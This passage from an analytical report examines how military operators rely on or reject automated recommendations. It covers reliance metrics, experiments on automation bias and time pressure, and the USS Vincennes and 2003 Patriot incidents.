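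The rule can also be stated as the strength of evidence needed for an override. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models a person and an automated module classifying possible targets, calculates the best cut-off from the same two factors, how common each case is and the ratio of harms to benefits. Here the software is right nine times for every time it is wrong, and following wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. A contradicting report therefore justifies an override if it is more than 9/4, or 2.25, times likelier when the software is wrong than when it is right. As software improves, operators should need stronger evidence to reject its advice. If the software were wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the figure would be about 25, and the sensor's report would not be enough.

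The calculation assumes that the report is new information. If the software had already used the sensor's data to label the truck, the report would probably add less. A second report of the same strength would raise the chance of error to about 74 per cent if it were independent, but would add nothing if it only repeated the first.

It also assumes that an override prevents the harm, as holding fire does for the driver of a milk lorry. But suppose the software chooses a weapon that would let a launcher escape, and the weapon the operator picks instead fails half the time. Overriding then prevents only half of C2, so the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The operator should still override at 36 per cent, which is just above the new threshold.

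No operator will do this arithmetic in eight seconds, but a unit's staff can do it beforehand and give operators a simple rule, such as holding fire whenever an independent source contradicts a label.

### The operator's own first answer

When an operator accepts right advice, the advice may have changed their mind or only confirmed what they already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell from these whom the person relied on. The remaining cases yield two measures:

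relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both percentages would ideally be 100. In the earlier calculation, only the software was right on 30 problems and only the battle manager on 10. The manager who rejected the software's answer on 3 of those 30 and 5 of those 10 has a relative AI reliance of 90 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 50 per cent. The suspicious manager, who rejected it on 9 of the 30 and 8 of the 10, has 70 and 80 per cent. The more accepting manager's team still scored higher, because the first percentage is based on 30 problems and the second on only 10. A unit that reports the two percentages should therefore also report the number of cases used to calculate each.

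Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, some of whom saw explanations of the AI's advice. According to a later review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), the explanations affected how often people switched to right advice but did not significantly affect how often they resisted wrong advice. A single accuracy score would have combined the two results.

Operators can also judge individual cases well only if the AI's mistakes are recognisable. For example, an operator can learn that the software ignores cloud cover. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, with no detectable pattern, the best policy is to always follow whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate on average. Operators can't learn to spot errors that look exactly like right answers, so we can't infer anything about an operator from a low score on such errors.

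Marusich and colleagues list asking for a first answer among the techniques that make people think harder about AI advice, so a test that uses this method may show operators at their best. In practice, an operator with one minute to decide about a drone may have no time for a first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of procedure.

Researchers also disagree about what to call over-reliance. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, most would call that appropriate reliance. But Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme that calls it "beneficial over-reliance", on the grounds that the technology has dominated the person's judgement. Anyone who reads that operators over-relied on a tool needs to know which definition the testers used.

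### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

An operator can do badly by following the software too often or too rarely, or by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each problem costs. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. Then they calculate three scores to compare with the person's actual score:

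- The baseline is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the best score that anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases in which to do so.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, which is how much is lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, which is how much is lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both as a share of the possible gain, the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

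For the two battle managers, the baseline is the software's 80. Suppose that they and the software disagreed only on the 40 problems that one side got right and the other got wrong, and that the information on the screen was enough to tell which was which. The benchmark is then 90, and the possible gain is 10 points:

| | More accepting manager | Suspicious manager |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the software when they disagreed | 32 of 40 (80%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
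| Best possible score at that rate | 88 | 83 |
| Actual score | 82 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 20% | 70% |
| Discrimination loss | 60% | 40% |

The suspicious manager was better at spotting the software's mistakes but rejected its advice far too often. This manager's losses add up to more than 100 per cent because the team did worse than the software alone. The suspicious manager would gain most from training in accepting more advice, and the more accepting one from training in recognising bad advice.

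Guo and colleagues score decisions by their pay-offs, so the same method can account for one kind of mistake being worse than another. If following wrong advice loses four points and rejecting right advice loses one, the more accepting manager loses 23 points on the 40 disputed problems (three for rejecting right advice three times and 20 for following wrong advice five times), while the suspicious manager loses 17.

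Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. General advice to be more sceptical would therefore have made little difference, because people needed help to see which answers were doubtful.

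In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The benchmark was barely higher than the baseline because people's own answers added so little to the AI's. Even someone who always chose perfectly between the two answers would have gained hardly anything, so a poor team score in such a task is not evidence of poor judgement by the operator.

In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own first. Predicting first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. So asking people for their own answer first, as Schemmer and colleagues do, can change how often they follow an AI without helping them recognise its mistakes.

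The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't apply when an operator keeps the recommended aircraft but changes the weapon. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't distinguish discrimination loss caused by people misjudging the AI from loss caused by people misjudging themselves.

### Is trust the wrong target?

All these measures require someone to judge which recommendations were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can do this for many decisions. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, but the recommendation covered only distance, and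 the hiker also needed to consider shelter, waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits only what decision theory calls small-world problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as success. In large-world problems, some of these are unknown or disputed, whereas calibration requires a right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. They apply the same objection to Guo and colleagues, whose calculations assume that someone has already settled what each outcome is worth. In their view, following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, and delegation is only one way to handle uncertainty. They want researchers to study whether people and software have identified the right goals and options before asking whether anyone should trust the answer.

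In the drone example, the software may be right that the drone can reach the launcher fastest and has enough fuel. But an operator who trusts that ranking completely and sends the drone leaves the patrol without cover. A test that checked only the ranking would record this as well-calibrated trust.

The National Academies committee also doubted that calibration is enough. It cited experiments in which better-calibrated trust did not improve performance, and noted that calibration makes no difference when the person and the software tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. It can make sense to rely on software that is worse than a person at a task if this frees the person for something more important.

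But many of the questions operators have to judge are small-world problems, such as whether a weapon has the range to reach a target, or whether the vehicle under the trees is a rocket launcher or a milk lorry. Someone can often find out later what the vehicle was. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such well-defined problems, and an operator who can't tell good labels from bad ones will make serious mistakes however carefully they have thought about their goals. Marusich and colleagues still aim for calibration in uncertain, fast-moving conditions, but treat it as something people must continually update, perhaps with live cues when their reliance drifts.

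Lee and See's idea of specificity also answers part of the objection. An operator whose trust is specific enough relies on the ranking for time and fuel, but not for whether the unit can spare the drone, because the software may never have received the patrol's request. Testers can check whether the operator knows about this limit. If competent commanders would disagree about whether the launcher or the patrol matters more, testers can't score the final choice the same way and can only ask whether the operator noticed that there was a choice to make.

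## When do operators follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Experiments with known right answers can measure how often people follow wrong advice (automation bias) and reject right advice (algorithm aversion). Few such experiments have used military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested future army officers and called their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

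### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The researchers compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

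To measure bias and aversion, they used the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, in which people could check it against the picture:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a wrong recommendation** | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| **Did not switch to a right recommendation** | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| **All trials counted** | 1,592 | 516 |

The percentages are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the error was impossible. Cadets received wrong advice, and so could follow it, in only about half of their trials. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

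The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and about 44 per cent of all their trials came with an algorithm's advice, which suggests about 519 easier trials with advice. The table lists 516, almost the same number. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a person about half the time, so there should have been only about 260 contradictions.

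The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who answered correctly and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed were counted as rejecting right advice.

A rough calculation suggests that the cadets were much more willing than the public to accept a correction, although the published figures show no difference. It assumes that the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, and that their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, 77 per cent. Right advice would then have contradicted their first answers only 59 times. They switched 29 times (258 minus 229), so they would have rejected right advice in 30 of those 59 cases, or 51 per cent. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52 per cent in practice, gives 304 of 382 cases, or 80 per cent.

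The practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers in the real rounds were probably less accurate, and the true percentages will differ from these. Even so, the table does not show that people reject almost half of the right advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they feel sure of it, without distrusting the algorithm.

### Does training explain the difference?

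Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale).

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. Someone who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape has a reason to reject a wrong label, but someone who is guessing may be sensible to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly undergone extensive testing. Some of what the researchers count as automation bias in the public may therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

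The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person who can identify 77 per cent of aircraft would get three or fewer out of five correct about a third of the time. The adjustment therefore probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

The same model gives little support for AI education as the cause, because people with higher scores on the AI index were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The model may have missed a more complicated relationship, because it tests only whether errors rise or fall steadily with the index.

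The public also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in May 2025, after language models had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The cadets also all came from one country's academy, 72 per cent of them were men (against 43 per cent of the public), and only 236 of the 529 invited finished the survey. To find out whether the training works, West Point would have to give it to a random selection of cadets and compare their test results with those of the rest.

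The cadets also differed from the public in responding to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It would be one in an operations centre if the label were accurate. In the experiment, however, the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by responding to it.

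Their answers about trust would not have predicted any of this. The cadets scored 0.61 on the overall trust index and the public 0.59. The groups did differ on one question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More of the public agreed than disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

### What serving officers say

The evidence from serving officers is mostly about their opinions, which may not predict what they do. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in the US military. In this type of survey, people judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random. Kahn and colleagues cite the experiment and an earlier survey of cadets as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

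### A little experience with AI

The members of the public came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. People with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience.

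Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who have never used AI are wary of it, while those who have used it a few times, mostly with good results, think they understand it but haven't yet learned where it fails.

The study is large, and its samples were representative of adults in seven countries and of urban adults in China and Russia. But it provides little evidence about experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, so most of those at the top of the scale had used and heard about AI a good deal without knowing how it works. The researchers also didn't assign experience at random, and people who seek out AI may differ in other ways from people who avoid it. Still, the result gives a commander some reason to doubt that a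 short introduction to a new tool will make staff more careful with it.

### What a 30-second limit did

Operators often have less time than they need to check a recommendation. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a University of Pennsylvania study by Shaw and Nave (2026), people followed wrong advice about as often with time pressure as without it, but those who rejected it under time pressure were less likely to find the right answer themselves. Gupta (2026) simplified this result in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article about military AI, which cited the study as showing that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

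Participants solved puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult or ignore an AI chatbot built into the survey, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

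In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, some with access to the chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened it. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which means people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

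The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm it did. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent against 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The time limit came in the second experiment, with 485 people, most of them online volunteers. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, and people with no limit 74.6 per cent. The tripled odds come from a later analysis that pools all three of the study's experiments. Shaw and Nave sorted the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong into three outcomes. The column without a limit is worked out from the rounded changes they report:

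| When the chatbot was wrong | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Person followed it** | about 76% | 80% |
| **Person rejected it and was right** | about 18% | 6% |
| **Person rejected it and was still wrong** | about 6% | 14% |

The odds in Gupta's article compare the top row with the middle one. About four people followed the chatbot for each person who rejected it and was right when there was no limit, and about 13 did with the limit. The odds tripled mostly because successful rejections fell by two-thirds, while the share who followed the chatbot rose by only about four points. Shaw and Nave's estimate of the odds ratio, 3.19, is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

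As with the infrared weapon and the cloud, rejecting a bad plan helps only if the operator can find a better one, and 30 seconds may not be long enough. A warning about blind trust would not help an officer who has already stopped trusting the plan.

The 30-second limit also seems to have made people less likely to follow right advice. They followed it 67.4 per cent of the time with the limit and 80.3 per cent without it. Some may have run out of time before typing an answer. Others may have rejected the advice because the right answers to these puzzles look wrong at first, and 30 seconds was too short to see why they were right. The difference between the limit's effects on right and wrong advice was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

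It is unclear how far these results apply to software that makes recommendations unprompted. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that showing people an AI's answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult it. People who open a chatbot have chosen to seek its help, so they may be more willing to follow its advice than an operator who sees a label appear on a screen.

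In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 online volunteers a small payment for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These people rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3. People could do better when they had a reason to and could see their results, so much of the error in the other experiments came from not checking. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

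### Advice that arrives before the operator has looked

When an AI puts a yellow box labelled "rocket launcher" on a video, the operator sees its judgement before forming their own. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), funded by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tested whether this timing makes a difference.

Seventeen people with an average age of 24 wore virtual-reality headsets showing the view from a drone crossing a dimly lit landscape. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it for two and a half seconds, during which they had to decide whether the object was a target. The marker turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if not. In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time, while in others it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent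 of the time.

When the AI was right, people answered correctly 87.1 per cent of the time with the fast version and 90.3 per cent with the slow one. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 50.2 and 61.1 per cent. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance" and that people who see the object first can resist a wrong label.

That may be true, but the slow AI was also more reliable. If people rely more on reliable software, its mistakes should have been harder to resist, so the difference in reliability probably doesn't explain the result. A more likely problem is that the researchers told people to answer as quickly as they could. Some may have pressed the button before the slow AI showed its colour, and so had no wrong advice to resist. Based on the two reliability rates, each person also saw few mistakes, about 33 from the fast AI and 15 from the slow one.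 The paper describes the workload as constant in one place and as varying between blocks in another, so we can't tell from the study what effect workload had.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by having a computer combine different participants' answers as if they had voted. With the slow AI's wrong advice, teams of eight reached 100 per cent accuracy. With the fast AI's wrong advice, they reached at most 74 per cent, because the same wrong colour had misled most of the members on the same objects. The members never spoke to each other, so the figures don't describe a real staff, but a real staff can be misled in the same way. If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a battle captain all look at the same yellow box and agree that the truck is a launcher, the commander has closer to one independent opinion than three.

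### Reliable software and the effort of checking

People tend to check software less when it has been right for a long time. Seeing a tool perform badly gives an operator a reason to watch it more closely afterwards. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

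Operators can have reasons besides laziness for not checking recommendations. Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds and always reveals any mistake. If the software is wrong once in ten recommendations, the operator spends an average of 200 seconds on checks for every mistake found. If it is wrong once in a hundred, they spend 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. An operator with radio calls to answer may reasonably stop checking recommendations about fuel. Half an hour of checking is still worthwhile if it avoids killing the driver of the milk lorry, but the operator has to do it every shift and will rarely see the benefit.

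Under a heavy workload, operators have to take the 20 seconds for each check from another job. Poor data can make checking impossible. In Kahn and colleagues' harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features was sometimes completely hidden, so nobody could verify the answer. Horowitz and Kahn consider the effects of time limits and task difficulty well established by earlier research, and they also found in their own survey that task difficulty affected reliance.

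Operators can also overestimate how much a run of good results proves. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 21 per cent chance of making 30 right recommendations in a row. An operator who has just seen such a run might think the software never fails, when it fails once in 20 times.

How much a software failure hurts performance also depends on the kind of help the software gives. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people assign friendly units to enemy targets. One version of the software only organised the information, and three others recommended what to do. Each was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Reliable automation made people faster. At 80 per cent reliability, accuracy fell more when the software gave a wrong recommendation than when it failed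 at organising information. At 60 per cent, failures of either kind of software hurt performance.

This fits the idea that effort affects whether people catch wrong advice. A person who receives organised information still has to compare the options, and may notice that a distance looks wrong. A person who receives a recommendation can skip that work, and is more likely to do so if the software is usually right. The study had only 18 participants, so it is better evidence that the kind of help matters than of the size of the effect.

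Imperfect automation also affects professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, studied air traffic controllers using software that warned them when aircraft were likely to come too close to each other. The controllers noticed these conflicts sooner and more often with reliable software than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect. It tended to be worse when the software missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

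That tendency, if real, is easy to explain. A false alarm directs the controller to two aircraft that they can see are safely apart, but they will find a missed conflict only if they are still scanning the whole screen. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw the same distinction between wrong and missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They study each at the first failure after a run of correct performance, when the operator has had no warning that the software can fail. Kahn and colleagues' experiment did not cover missing advice, because people who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. We therefore can't infer from the cadets' low rate of following wrong labels whether they would notice a launcher that the software had failed to mark.

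### Why people reject right advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that a failure increases distrust even of a system that is normally very reliable.

An operator who stops using a tool because of one mistake after a long run of correct recommendations has usually overreacted. Suppose a tool's first 30 recommendations are right and the next is wrong. A common way to estimate its reliability is to add one success and one failure to its record, so that a short run of successes doesn't produce an estimate of 100 per cent. With this method, the estimate falls from 31 out of 32, or 97 per cent, before the mistake to 31 out of 33, or 94 per cent, after it.

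But a mistake can also reveal a pattern, such as a failure to account for cloud, and then the operator is right to doubt similar advice. If an experimenter records only how often people reject advice after a mistake, an operator who doubts only similar advice and one who gives up on the tool will both count as less reliant.

People's self-confidence also affects whether they follow advice. Chong and colleagues (2022), whose experiments Horowitz and Kahn describe, found that people with little self-confidence were readier to accept an AI's advice, while very confident people sometimes rejected it unfairly. They also found that people often blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and so kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. The air traffic controllers with imperfect software, by contrast, felt more confident about working without it than those with reliable software did.

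An experienced officer may therefore reject right advice out of justified pride in their own skill, and a new one may follow wrong advice because they assume the mistake is theirs. The confident officer may also take longer to learn, because if their alternative works tolerably well, nobody finds out that the software had a better plan. When an officer follows wrong advice and strikes the wrong vehicle, there is usually an investigation.

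## What happened when crews misjudged their systems in real operations?

The fullest public record comparing what a system showed with what its crew believed concerns the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's flight on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Two senior commanders reviewed the findings and added their own opinions, which sometimes conflict.

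### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Three minutes later, one of the ship's guns jammed. The crew turned the ship at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had received intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it did not match any departure on the crew's airline schedule.

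Aegis could measure the aircraft's position, speed and height but could not identify its type, and the radar operators could not judge its size. Their clues to its identity came from its transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, as the fact-checking site Snopes points out.

About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification saw a different code, Mode II 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send Mode II. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground near Bandar Abbas, though nobody could confirm this. The sailor was using a separate device that queries whatever lies at a set distance, which the operator has to change by hand as the target moves. He had first set it to the area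 around Bandar Abbas, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screens in front of the captain.

The table compares the recorded data with what the crew reported or did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded by Aegis | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft detected at 47 miles; Mode III code 6760 | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
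| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles; still only Mode III | Announce Mode II and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Tell the task force commander that an F-14 is approaching |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | Captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Report that the aircraft is descending; captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, 385 knots | Launch two missiles |

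The ship's report after the engagement described a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The aircraft was about 5,000 feet higher and 60 knots slower, and it had been climbing since takeoff.

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who feared that officers busy with the gunboat fight would forget about the aircraft. He called out updates whenever the internal voice channel was free, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical experts who joined the inquiry suggested that he had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects or misperceives data that do not fit. Three colleagues also believed the aircraft was descending, but the reviewers could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

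The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain, Rogers, kept his own display set to the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude as it changed.

The coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, while the recorded altitude rose by nearly 300 feet per mile between 16 and 12 miles. The aircraft covered a mile in about nine and a half seconds, so anyone who had read its altitude twice, ten seconds apart, would have seen whether it was climbing or descending.

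But someone had to think of doing this during a fight. Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar detected the aircraft and about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

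Rogers would have had to hold fire to override his crew's conclusion that the aircraft was an F-14, even though it was heading for his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. He had already refused once, when his adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, because the ship had picked up no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. One officer had called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else questioned the F-14 identification.

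The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that the correct altitude alone would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and the other signs of danger remained. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Investigators could not recover the records of what Rogers and his adviser called up on their own consoles.

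Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much checking to expect from the adviser. Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every report during a battle and recommended cancelling the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe still wanted air-defence officers to confirm important reports, particularly any that change the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire.

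### Had Aegis identified the airliner?

The inquiry does not support the claim by some authors that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing in an airline corridor and sending a Mode III code, which airliners use. A person could reasonably infer from this that it was an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had also sent Mode III codes and flown along airline routes. The crew supplied the only identities attached to the track, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then F-14. Crowe noted that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft.

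Aegis recorded no Mode II code for this aircraft, and Snopes writes that no console showed one. But Crist concluded that the separate device had received the signal once. The crew therefore had one real but misleading clue about the aircraft's identity, and a report of a descent that contradicted the recorded data.

Sailors on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, guessed correctly from similar data. One of them read the aircraft's altitude and Mode III code and concluded that it was a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service. He and a colleague recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* separately decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. But the crew of the *Sides* had an easier job, because their ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight towards it.

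The *Vincennes* crew's recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area of a single control centre in Oman. Ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so a crew that judged from past challenges would have greatly underestimated how common airliners were.

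Crowe repeated the crew's mistaken account in his first public statement, saying that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists these claims beside Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely largely on witnesses, several of whom sincerely remembered a descent.

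### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong classification from its system. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer classifies each object its radar tracks, using features such as speed and flight path. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the computer at a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both men on board.

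*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its airfield. The crew on the ground sent it a friend-or-foe query and received no answer, which fitted the classification because a missile would not answer either.

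The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

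To override the system, the crew would have had to wait before firing. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, as the system had labelled it, waiting could have let it destroy the battery's radar and kill people nearby. The crew needed a reason to think the label was probably wrong, and their training had given them little practice in finding one.

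Patriot operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks, according to the *Report on Patriot System Performance* (2005) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a small chance of misclassifying each one would produce some false alarms. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

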